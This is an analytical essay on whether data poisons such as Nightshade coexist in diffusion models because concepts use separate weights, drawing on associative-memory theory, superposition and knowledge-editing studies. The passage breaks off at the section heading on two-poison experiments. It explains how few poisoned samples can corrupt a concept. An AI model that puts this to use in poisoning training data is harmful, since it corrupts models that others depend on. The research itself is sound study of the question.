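# Do concepts occupy separate parameters in diffusion models, and is that why distinct poisons do not interfere?

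## The claim, and three meanings of "sparse"

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Adobe Firefly, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images, often gathered from the web, so anyone can try to spoil what a later model draws for a particular word by publishing images with misleading captions. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Nightshade, which a group at the University of Chicago published in 2024, poisons one chosen word at a time. The group presents it as a way for artists and studios to discourage unauthorized training on their work.

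*Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation by one of Nightshade's developers, describes a model that carried two of these poisons at once. One made "dog" produce cats, and the other made "fantasy art" produce impressionism. A prompt with both phrases produced a cat in an impressionist style. This is a little surprising, because both poisons changed the same network, which has no parameters set aside in advance for dogs, and one would expect some damage where the two changes overlapped.

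Each concept (an object or style named by a word in a prompt) may occupy its own small set of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Changing one concept would then leave the others alone. Nightshade hints at an explanation like this in half a sentence, calling it "model sparsity". If it is correct, one model should be able to absorb a great many unrelated changes. Otherwise, something else keeps the two poisons from interfering, and it may stop working after fewer changes.

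### How the models work

Most current research on poisoning concerns latent diffusion models, which *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes as the dominant design. A latent diffusion model has three main parts. An image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers. A text encoder, often CLIP, turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. A denoising network generates the image, and nearly everything relevant to this report happens inside it.

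In training, the computer adds random noise to a compressed picture and the denoising network has to predict that noise, with the caption as a guide. The error on one example is

‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that was really there, z the noisy picture, t the amount of noise, c the caption's vectors and θ the full set of the network's weights. The training procedure then moves each weight a little in whichever direction would have reduced the error. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

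The prompt enters the model through the cross-attention layers. Each place in the unfinished picture has a vector q, and each word in the prompt has two vectors, a key k and a value v. For each place, the layer scores every word by comparing its k with q, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds the words' v vectors, weighted by those proportions, to that place. Researchers can plot the proportions for one word as a greyscale map over the picture. For "a photo of bird", the map for "bird" is bright where the bird is.

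The keys and values come from multiplying the text encoder's vectors by two matrices, W_K and W_V, which are the same for every word. Words could in principle still use separate weights, since a word whose vector was mostly zeros would use only a few columns of each matrix. But text encoders generally produce vectors with hardly any zeros, so at least in these layers, any separation would be a matter of degree.

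Developers either train a model from scratch or fine-tune a finished one by continuing to train it on new data. Ding and colleagues point out that in both cases the image encoder and the text encoder normally stay fixed. When they do, a poison in the training data cannot change how the text encoder processes the word "dog", so whatever it changes must be in the denoising network.

### Poisons, backdoors and edits

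A poison is a set of training examples meant to make a model draw the wrong thing for one concept. The thing it draws instead is the destination concept. In an example from Ding and colleagues, "bird" is the poisoned concept and a chandelier is the destination. A poison is meant to work on ordinary prompts such as "a photo of bird", whereas a backdoor's planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, the trigger. Most early backdoors in image generators also required more access than poisoning does. Their designers assumed the attacker could control the training loss or the denoising steps, while a poisoner only contributes data.

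Model owners also make targeted changes, by fine-tuning or by changing the weights directly. They may want to erase an artist's style or correct what a word produces, while trying to keep every other concept stable. Ding and colleagues set this work aside as a different problem, which is fair for a study of attacks, but the purpose of a change hardly matters to the question of where concepts are stored. Poisoning, fine-tuning on one concept and rewriting weights by hand are all edits, meaning deliberate, targeted changes to what a model does with one concept or fact. Interference is when an edit also alters the model's behaviour on another edit, or on a concept nobody edited. The dog and fantasy-art poisons are puzzling because they interfered so little.

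### Three properties that share a word

"Sparse" can describe the training data, the weights or the activity inside a network.

*Data sparsity* means that each concept appears in only a small share of the training examples. It is a property of the dataset, so one can measure it by counting captions before training a model.

*Parameter separation* is the hypothesis that different concepts depend on largely different weights. Testing it requires examining a trained network rather than counting captions, for instance by changing some weights and recording which concepts the network then generates less well.

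*Activation sparsity* means that only a few internal features are active when the network processes any one input. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something such as fur or a straight edge. Two prompts may each activate very few features and still activate the same ones.

Any of these can hold without the other two. If a training set has a thousand concepts, each in a thousandth of the captions, and every weight and feature of a small network contributes to every picture, only the data are sparse. If the training set is half dogs and half chairs, and the network handles dog prompts with one half of its weights and chair prompts with the other, using all the features in that half, the parameters are completely separate. But neither concept is rare, and half of all the features are active at any moment. If the training set is half corgis and half huskies, and only ten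 of the network's thousand features respond to any one picture, the activations are very sparse. But eight of those ten features (fur, a tail, four legs and so on) are the same for both breeds, and so are the weights that compute them, so an edit to corgis could easily damage the network's pictures of huskies.

### How rare a concept is in the training data

Data sparsity is the best established of the three. Nightshade measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used open dataset of about 600 million captioned images. The captions contain 22,833 distinct valid English words. The paper treated every noun as a concept and calculated the share of captions containing it. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions.

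Counting single words may understate how many training examples a concept has, because a model also learns something about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy". So Shan's group made a second count that adds the examples for related words, meaning words whose CLIP vectors lie within a set distance of the concept's own. They chose the distance from measurements on synonyms. Their figures below show how much this changes the count for ten words common in Midjourney prompts.

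| Concept | Share of examples, word alone | Share with related words |
|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| face | 0.13% | 0.85% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% |
| palette | 0.018% | 0.38% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

By the wider count, "dragon" roughly doubles, "fantasy" barely changes, and "neon" grows almost fortyfold, but more than 92% of concepts still stay below 0.2%. The dataset is so large that a concept at 0.04% still has 240,000 pictures.

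Other groups have found the same long tail. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five image-text datasets, including LAION-Aesthetics. They used a stricter test, counting a concept only if it appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture. Over two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies. The stricter test matters because in about 14% of the LAION-Aesthetics pairs, the caption and the picture had no listed concept in common. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a similar long tail for the thousand object classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, in two other LAION collections.

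Across 34 models, 24 of them image generators, Udandarao and colleagues found that performance on a concept rises linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples gives about the same improvement. They also assembled 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and found that image generators often drew them wrongly or not at all.

It also explains why poisoning takes so few samples. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that an attacker must corrupt more than 5% of the training set to plant a backdoor, and around 20% to do general damage. For a model trained on hundreds of millions of images, even 1% would mean millions of poisoned pictures. But someone who targets only "dog" just has to outweigh the clean images of dogs and related concepts, such as puppies and wolves. In a model that the group trained from scratch, the number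 of poison samples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean examples related to the concept, and came to about 2% of them. An attack counted as successful if an automatic classifier put more than 90% of the generated pictures in some category other than the poisoned concept. Shan attributes the low percentage to the consistency of the poison samples, which push the weights the same way, whereas clean pictures of dogs vary so much that the weight adjustments they cause partly cancel.

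Another result from these tests fits poorly with the idea that concepts occupy separate compartments. Among 15 objects of varying rarity, the rarer ones were easier to poison, and a count that included related words predicted this better than a count of the word alone. Clean pictures of puppies therefore seem to protect "dog", which they could hardly do if "puppy" and "dog" had nothing in common inside the denoising network. This tells us little about concepts as far apart as dogs and fantasy art, but it suggests that any separation is not word by word.

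### From rare data to separate weights

The Nightshade paper's case for coexistence rests on two passages. Section 3.2 introduces data sparsity, which it calls "concept sparsity", and explains why this sparsity makes a model vulnerable. Section 6.5 reports that poisons on different concepts coexist and calls this unsurprising "given our discussion on model sparsity", citing section 3.2.

Section 3.2 is entirely about training examples. It describes concept sparsity as "an intrinsic characteristic of the datasets" and does not discuss model sparsity or weights. Shan's dissertation, written a year later, repeats the sentence word for word except for the section number it cites, and adds no further argument.

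"Model sparsity" may have been a slip for "concept sparsity". Other researchers have taken the idea to be about data. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of hidden logos in generated images, uses concept sparsity to mean that the training data for any single concept is limited. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise says that many concepts have relatively few training images, so a few dozen poisoned ones can shift what a word produces.

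To conclude that concepts use separate weights, one would also need to show that concepts with different training examples come to depend on different weights, and that a poison changes only the weights its own concept depends on. Neither follows from rarity. In the training procedure above, a single picture of a dog can adjust weights all over the denoising network, including the W_K and W_V matrices that every other word uses. A concept that supplies one example in a thousand adjusts those matrices less often than a common one does, but it still shares them with other concepts.

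A more modest argument, which may be what the group had in mind, doesn't depend on any claim about weights. The dog poison has to outweigh clean pictures of dogs, and the fantasy-art poison has to outweigh clean pictures of fantasy art. Since both concepts are rare, hardly any training example is relevant to both. Adding the fantasy-art poison adds no dog examples, clean or poisoned, so the evidence for what "dog" means stays the same. If the fantasy-art examples did shift the model's learned meaning of "dog" during training, the dog examples in the same run would tend to shift it back.

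This is a decent but incomplete reason to expect two poisons to coexist when they go into one training run. It shows that the two sets of examples are compatible, but leaves open whether a single set of weights can fit both, or a hundred such sets. It also doesn't cover edits made one after another, where training on the later edit no longer includes the earlier edit's examples, which could repair the damage.

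Right after the dissertation's sentence on coexistence, Shan makes an argument that points the other way. He is discussing why a model that takes on hundreds of poisons loses its general ability to draw what prompts ask for. He suggests that these models start with coarse features (a medium-sized animal, say) and later refine them into a dog, and that poisons damage the coarse features that many concepts share. Poisoning fantasy art, he writes, "will slightly degrade model's performance on all artwork". If so, the weights behind fantasy art also serve other art, and two poisons coexist because the damage they do to shared weights is small or has no visible effect.

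Later work mostly starts from the premise that concepts share structure in the model. Ding and colleagues, a team that includes Shan, observe that all the Nightshade findings were empirical. They build their own theory by treating cross-attention as one large matching task between words and visual features, which gets harder as the number of poisoned concepts grows. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains the spread of a poison from "dog" to "wolf" by shared structure in the space of text vectors. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a paper on planting many backdoors in one model, attributes part of their mutual interference to overlapping cross-attention. None of this refutes parameter separation for unrelated concepts, but the hypothesis needs evidence from inside the models, because the frequency figures cannot establish it.

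### A strict and a weak form

"Largely different weights" is too vague to test, so we first need to define what would count as evidence. Let Δ_dog be the list of changes the dog poison makes to the weights, where each entry is a weight's value after the edit minus its value before. Let Δ_art be the same list for the fantasy-art poison.

In the strict form of the hypothesis, the two changes affect disjoint sets of weights, so Δ_art is zero wherever Δ_dog is nonzero. All concepts may still share the weights that give the model its general ability to draw, as long as neither change alters them.

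The weak form allows both edits to change the same weights. It requires only that the two changes be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the sum of their entry-by-entry products is close to zero compared with the sizes of the changes. For example, a model with two weights could output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with input (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "fantasy art". A dog edit that adds 1 to both weights raises the output for "dog" by 2 but leaves the output for "fantasy art" unchanged, because the two contributions cancel. A fantasy-art edit that adds 1 to w₁ and subtracts 1 from w₂ likewise leaves the output for "dog" unchanged. The edits don't interfere, even though each one changes both weights.

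Real denoising networks are not linear and their inputs are not so conveniently arranged, so the cancellation can only be approximate. How close it can get, and why large networks have so much room for it, are theoretical questions. They involve the related idea of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

The two forms are easy to confuse because disjoint weight changes are always perpendicular, so finding that two changes are perpendicular is consistent with both. Supporting the strict form requires showing that the edits share fewer weights than chance would predict. If each edit altered a random tenth of the network's weights, about nine-tenths of the weights changed by one edit would be untouched by the other, even if the network did not store concepts in separate weights.

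They also lead to different expectations about how many edits a model can hold. Under the strict form, the number of parameters sets the limit. The image generators that Udandarao and colleagues tested have between 0.4 and 4.3 billion parameters. Divided equally among the 22,833 words in the LAION-Aesthetic captions, that would give each word between 17,500 and 188,000 weights of its own, with none left for what all pictures have in common. Edits to different words would not interfere with each other, however many there were. Under the weak form, each edit leaves a small error in everything else that uses the same weights. These errors are too small to notice with two poisons, but they add up as more edits are made.

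## Theory: how edits can share weights without colliding

For a single weight matrix, we can calculate how large the errors under the weak form are, and how quickly they add up.

### A weight matrix as a memory

A matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector v = Wk. Since the 1970s, researchers have described such a matrix as a linear associative memory, which returns the value v when given the key k. "Key" here means any vector that enters the matrix, a wider meaning than it has in attention. For the cross-attention matrix W_V, the key in this sense is a word's text vector, and the value is what that word contributes to the picture.

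Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, used this idea to edit StyleGAN, a type of image generator that preceded diffusion models. In their work, a key describes one location in an unfinished picture, and the same key matches similar places in many pictures. They changed what one layer returned for certain keys, which made a model that generates churches draw trees growing out of the towers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to language models. Their editor, ROME, can, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

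Suppose key k should return a new value v*. The matrix currently returns Wk, so the change has to supply the difference v* − Wk, known as the residual. Many changes would do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

change in W = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this update by k cancels the kᵀk and leaves exactly the residual. It is the smallest update that does so, because any further change would act only on directions perpendicular to k and would not affect the output for k. Ordinary training arrives at the same update, because the gradient of the squared error on this one example is always some column vector times kᵀ, so repeated small steps add up to the formula above. The formula therefore describes fine-tuning on one example as well as rewriting by hand, at least for a single matrix.

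Now take another key, k′, which nobody meant to edit. Its output changes by

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk)

If both keys have length one, the fraction is their cosine similarity. A key with similarity 0.1 to the edited one receives a tenth of the change. A perpendicular key receives none, even though the edit altered every weight whose residual entry and key entry are both nonzero. Two edits alter disjoint sets of weights, as the strict form requires, only if their keys or their residuals have no nonzero positions in common.

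The weak form requires only that the two weight changes be nearly perpendicular. The formula shows that this explains coexistence only if the keys are nearly perpendicular too. The inner product of the two changes is proportional to the similarity of the keys times the similarity of the residuals, so the changes are perpendicular if either similarity is zero. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proves the version with residuals and proposes making them perpendicular to reduce interference. But suppose two concepts have identical keys, and one edit adds "cat" while the other adds "chandelier", in perpendicular directions. Each concept then receives both edits in full, even though the weight changes are perpendicular. Perpendicular keys would prevent these errors, whereas perpendicular residuals only keep them from adding up in one direction.

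### An illustration in 768 dimensions

This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not fitted to any diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each word of a prompt with 768 numbers. Suppose each concept's key were a random vector of length one in that space. The dot product of two keys would then be a sum of 768 small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. It would average zero, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Editing "dog" would therefore typically change the output for "fantasy art" by about 3.6% as much as it changed the output for "dog".

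Adding N independently calculated edits to the matrix produces errors at any other key. These errors have random signs, so their total grows with √N rather than N and is about √(N/768) times the size of one edit.

| Number of edits | Typical disturbance at another key, relative to one edit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.81 |

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about N/d for a linear memory with d-dimensional keys. This ratio is the square of the quantity in the table. Although every edit here uses every weight, two edits coexist almost perfectly, and it takes about five hundred for the interference to nearly overwhelm each edit. That two poisons coexist is therefore very weak evidence that they occupy separate parameters.

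A disturbance of 0.36 does not necessarily spoil a picture. That depends on whether the later layers still process the output as a dog. A classifier that only identifies the main object would miss a lot of damage.

### Superposition, and how much a matrix can hold

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) concludes from this kind of limit that a linear memory with d-dimensional keys must make retrieval errors once it stores more than d associations. But for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes superposition possible.

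*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

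The pentagon works only if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.31, so one active feature sends a false signal of 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to the other two. The network's output step subtracts a small constant and sets anything negative to zero, which can remove all four false signals. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this nonlinearity essential. But if two features on either side of a third are active together, the third receives 0.62, and some of that remains after the subtraction.

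In the toy networks, rarity leads to more overlap, which makes it harder to infer that rare concepts occupy separate weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes the same relationship in a network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, where rarer features lead to more superposition. It adds that one can measure superposition exactly only in toy models, because nobody has the true list of features for a real network.

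Features can have overlapping directions without sharing weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that each feature in the toy network has its own column of the weight matrix, and that removing the other columns hardly affects it. The network can combine superposition with separate parameters because each feature enters it as a separate number. A later matrix that received the squeezed vectors would not have a separate column for each feature. Neither do W_K and W_V, because the text vectors they receive have hardly any zeros.

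Such a matrix can store at most d arbitrary associations if it must return their exact values. It can store more if its output only has to be closer to the right answer than to any other on a fixed list. For that case, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, with random keys and values, the limit rises almost to d², the number of weights. They also trained such memories and recorded the largest set each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of these sets grew as predicted.

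*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved that, in the limit of large d, a d × d matrix can store n associations if 2n log n is less than d², and cannot if it is more. The logarithm arises because the right answer must outscore every wrong one. The right answer scores about one, while each wrong answer has a random score with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size, and recall fails when that largest score reaches one.

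For d = 768, the formula gives about 28,700 associations. If each key had a single nonzero entry, so that every association used its own column of weights, the matrix could hold only 768. Sharing weights therefore increases capacity about 37-fold, so training a network to store many associations would be unlikely to produce the strict form.

Capacity also depends on how the associations are stored. Adding up one term per association, as in the 768-dimension illustration, reaches a quarter of the optimal load, measured as n log n/d², according to Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. For d = 768, simple addition can therefore store about 8,200 associations. Its limit is lower because the right answers' scores vary widely, and some fall below the score of a wrong answer. Optimizing the weights for all the associations together raises each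 right answer's score just above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. In experiments at moderate sizes, the optimized matrices stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.

Beyond the threshold, the right answer can still rank high. Barnfield's group also analysed a looser test, which the right answer passes if it scores above the average of its strongest rivals. By their formula, a matrix with d = 768 could keep nearly all of about 145,000 right answers in the top tenth of the ranking.

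These thresholds limit the total number of associations a matrix can store, so they don't translate directly into a number of edits. An edit that makes "dog" return the value for "cat" replaces an association without adding one. By this count, a model could absorb an edit to every concept it has if all its weights were re-optimized together. However, Nichani and colleagues warn that the capacity of a linear memory may fall as low as d when many keys must return the same value. Many poisons that share a destination concept could therefore be harder to store than the same number with different destinations.

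A network also has to compute with what it stores. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing with m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters, although just representing the features can take as few as log m neurons. They also constructed networks for pairwise logical operations that need only about log m times more parameters than that minimum. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed deep networks of width d that imitate circuits of width about d^1.5, using special layers to correct errors. So small errors from overlap need not grow from layer to layer. Both papers construct their networks rather than train them, so their results don't establish whether trained image generators contain anything like these correcting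 layers.

### Where real networks depart from the illustration

Real keys are not random. Shan's group could use the distance between CLIP vectors to find related words only because those vectors reflect meaning. If "dog" and "puppy" had a similarity of 0.8, the one-fact edit to "dog" would give "puppy" 80% of the same change. This interference with concepts close in meaning to the edited one is called bleed-through. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a paper on editing long texts into language models, bounds the error at one key by a sum of that key's overlaps with the others, and warns that edits with similar keys overwrite each other. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of gradient training in which word frequency, as well as correlation between vectors, affected the interference between stored associations.

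Even a slight similarity shared by all keys can cause serious interference. If every pair of keys had a similarity of 0.1 and a hundred edits all pushed the output in the same direction, the errors would no longer cancel. They would total ten times the size of one edit, compared with 0.36 times in the illustration.

Editors can correct for much of this. Bau and colleagues derived the change that stores the new value while minimizing the total squared error on all existing associations. It replaces kᵀ in the edit formula with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ and rescales the result so that k still returns v*. Here C = KKᵀ, and the columns of K are the existing keys. ROME uses the same formula and estimates C from Wikipedia text.

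If a memory has two keys, (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, so a plain edit to the first key's output would change the second's almost as much. The keys share a large first coordinate, and only the second coordinate distinguishes them. C⁻¹ multiplies the first coordinate by 1/200 and the second by 1/2, so the corrected edit uses the direction (0.05, 0.5). The dot product of this direction with (10, −1) is zero, so the second key's output doesn't change.

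Another way to avoid interference is to solve for all the edits together. If the edited keys form the columns of K₁ and the residuals the columns of R, the change

R(K₁ᵀK₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀ

gives every edited key exactly its new value, as long as no key is a combination of the others. With edits made one at a time, a later edit disturbs an earlier one whenever their keys overlap. The joint solution has no such errors, but it can require much larger weight changes. For two keys with similarity 0.9 and opposite residuals, the change is about three times as large as for perpendicular keys.

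The joint solution also disturbs concepts outside the set. With random keys in 768 dimensions, it disturbs an unedited key by about √(N/(767 − N)) of one edit, which is 0.39 for 100 edits, 0.70 for 250 and 1.37 for 500. Adding up independent edits would disturb it less. If all the edits work but the untouched concepts deteriorate, joint training on the edits alone would be a natural explanation.

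Training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples is closer to solving for edited and unedited concepts together. This makes the modest argument from data sparsity more precise, because the clean pictures of everything else play the role of C. But there are far more than 768 concepts to protect, so a single matrix can't keep all their values exactly fixed. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the same difficulty in language models. Some editing methods confine their changes to directions that existing keys don't use. In practice, existing keys use every direction at least slightly, so these methods treat the least-used directions as free, and each edit slightly changes what the model already stored.

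Finally, networks have many layers, and most of them are not linear. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) explains that a linear memory given the sum of two keys returns the sum of their values, plus some noise. This would explain how a prompt that names two poisoned concepts could produce both a cat and an impressionist style. But a real cross-attention layer converts scores into proportions, and a change to W_K can shift a word's influence across the whole picture. Bau's group handled nonlinear layers by keeping the direction from the linear formula and finding the rest of the edit by numerical optimization.

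MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads many simultaneous edits over a range of layers. Editing one layer changes the inputs to all the later ones, and so their keys. MEMIT therefore has to recompute the keys and the remaining residuals as it goes, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. A nonlinear step may remove a small error, as in the pentagon, or make it visible if the output was close to a threshold. The √N rule is therefore a guide to how errors begin, but it can't be used to predict at which edit a diffusion model would fail.

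### Overlap measured in language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the ROME formula to a long series of edits. After n edits, the error at an unedited key kⱼ is the sum of the n residuals, each multiplied by a coefficient

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

where kᵢ is the key of the i-th edit. If p is 1, fact j receives the whole of edit i, and if p is 0 it receives none. The same expression gives the damage that later edits do to earlier ones.

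Using C⁻¹ amounts to whitening the keys, which means rotating and rescaling them so that as a group they spread equally in all directions. After whitening, p is the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of the edited one. The keys in the two-key example have a similarity of 0.98 before whitening but are perpendicular after it. Raw similarity can therefore badly overstate the interference that a corrected edit would cause.

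To measure p, Hu's group selected 128 facts that all their models could complete, such as a person's native language. They recorded the key at the last token (word or word fragment) of each subject's name and computed p for every pair. They did this at every layer of eleven models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The eleven were three sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, two of Llama 2, and one each of GPT-J, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

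In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero and a few were much larger. After whitening, the angles between keys in the last layers of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 clustered around 90 degrees. The raw keys did not show this pattern. This is roughly what the weak form requires, since a typical pair of facts is nearly perpendicular, but only for an editing method that corrects for C.

Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the distributions also tended to become more sharply peaked as models grew. The group measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values are near the centre and a few are extreme. Size did not reliably predict kurtosis across families, since the Llama 2 models had relatively low kurtosis despite being larger. Earlier layers generally had higher kurtosis than later ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models store facts with less superposition.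 Some of the trend would appear even if models organized facts the same way, because random keys are closer to perpendicular in wider layers, and kurtosis rises if a few pairs keep a p near 1 while all the others shrink.

In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a p of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest value was 0.13. Hu's group suggests that the paired facts are closely related, as with Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. On their account, editing one man's native language at that layer would also change the other's. But another of the seven pairs is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The pairs just below the seven are Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, a sports car, and Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX, a motorcycle.

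These names have the same endings, and the group took its keys from the last token of each name, in an early layer where the network has done little to combine that token with the rest. Shared spelling probably explains much of this list better than shared meaning does. If so, closeness in meaning doesn't reliably predict which edits will collide in early layers, and it would be better to compare the keys themselves.

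### Is superposition why repeated editing fails?

Language models can lose their abilities after many successive edits. Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" for this. For one linear layer with a fixed C, their algebra shows that editing is perfectly lossless only if every relevant p is zero. But imperfect editing is much less severe than a loss of abilities. They write that interference accumulates linearly, which requires errors that reinforce each other. Yet they also found that p averages about zero, and errors with random signs would largely cancel, growing only with the square root of the number of edits.

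In their direct test, they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and recorded the model's confidence in unrelated facts, which declined until the model forgot them. This shows that the damage occurs but doesn't isolate its cause. Results from ROME on GPT-J are hard to interpret because *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced sudden collapses of that model to the original implementation, and a corrected version made 5,000 successive edits without a collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes ROME's collapses to a mismatch between keys computed with random text before the subject and keys computed without it.

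A better test holds the keys constant and changes the update rule. Liu and colleagues ran such a test, making 2,000 successive edits to each of three language models. They used the same facts and token positions with both rules, so the overlap between keys was the same at the start. They counted an edit as working if the model gave the new answer the highest probability. With the ordinary rule, none of the edits worked at the end. With a rule that adds the keys of all earlier edits to C, so that each new edit avoids them, between 95.6% and 98.0% worked.

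The improvement also depended on which keys the rule protected. When the group replaced the earlier edits' keys with random ones, the weights grew somewhat more slowly than under the ordinary rule, but editing success fell. So superposition alone did not make 2,000 edits fail.

An update rule can work around moderate overlap between keys, but it fails when the keys are nearly identical. In another part of the experiment, the group moved the edits from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", which gave many edits nearly the same key. Even with the improved rule, only 54.7% of edits to Llama 3 worked after 300 edits, compared with 96.8% at the subject's name. After 2,000 edits at the last token, none worked.

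Interference also depends on the values that edits write. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) splits interference into the overlap between keys and the overlap between the changes that edits write. The editor AlphaEdit had far less overlap between keys than MEMIT, but its performance still fell as edits accumulated. Keeping the written changes perpendicular to earlier ones improved the results. This fits how errors add up. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they all point the same way, but to ten times if they are perpendicular to one another.

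Growing weights are a rival explanation. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the edited matrices of Llama 3 grew with every edit, to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT, while the surrounding layers stayed the same. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) recorded growth from about 106 to 20,947 in one matrix of GPT-J. Its method, which protects the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, sustained 20,000 edits to Llama 3. The two explanations are partly connected, since Liu's group proved that avoiding earlier keys also keeps the total weight change smaller when edits don't work against each other.

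The evidence indicates that edits interfere only when there is superposition. How soon that interference causes failure depends on how the edits are made, particularly on whether the procedure accounts for earlier edits and the model's other knowledge. All these measurements come from language models, so they only suggest a mechanism to test in diffusion models.

### What each explanation predicts

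All three explanations allow two distant poisons to coexist. Distinguishing between the explanations requires testing close pairs, large numbers of edits, or concepts that nobody edited. In the table, "data sparsity alone" means that concepts rarely share training examples, with no assumption about the weights.

| Case | Strict form: separate weights | Weak form: shared weights, nearly perpendicular keys | Data sparsity alone |
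|---|---|---|---|
| Two distant concepts | No interference, whether the edits come together or one after another | Slight interference, usually too small to see | Both edits succeed in one training run; no prediction for edits made one after another |
| Two close concepts | No interference if each has its own weights; any bleed-through means that they share some | Bleed-through in proportion to the similarity of the keys, less if training includes both concepts | Each concept's examples also count as evidence about the other, so the edits compete |
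| Many edits | No interference until the supply of separate weights runs out | Errors grow gradually, roughly with √N if they are independent and faster if they line up; joint training delays failure | No limit, provided each edit outweighs the clean examples for its own concept |
| Unedited concepts | No change | Small errors everywhere, growing with the number of edits and largest near the edited concepts | Little change while clean examples remain in training; no prediction without them |

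## Experiments with one or two poisons

The observation that distinct poisons coexist comes from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of a paper the Chicago group published in 2024. In most of their experiments, the group planted a single poison in a model. These experiments are more informative about interference than the one with two poisons, because the group also checked what had happened to concepts it had not poisoned.

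The group trained one image generator from scratch and updated three pretrained ones (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) by continuing to train them on 100,000 images, though the appendix gives 50,000. On either figure, 100 poison samples made up at most 0.2% of the images in an update, and the rest were clean. The poisons targeted 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

To measure attack success, the group had CLIP sort the generated pictures into categories. The attack counted as successful on a picture if CLIP put it in any category other than the poisoned concept. Unpoisoned models have a rate above zero but under 8% on this measure, because they sometimes generate the wrong thing and CLIP sometimes mislabels a good picture. The group also asked 185 people to judge how well pictures matched their prompts.

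This definition of success is loose. If "dog" is the poisoned concept, an image of a cat, a teapot or a grey smear counts as a success as long as CLIP doesn't label it a dog. A high success rate therefore can't show whether the poison changed only that concept or damaged the model generally, unless unpoisoned concepts are also tested.

### Two poisons in one model

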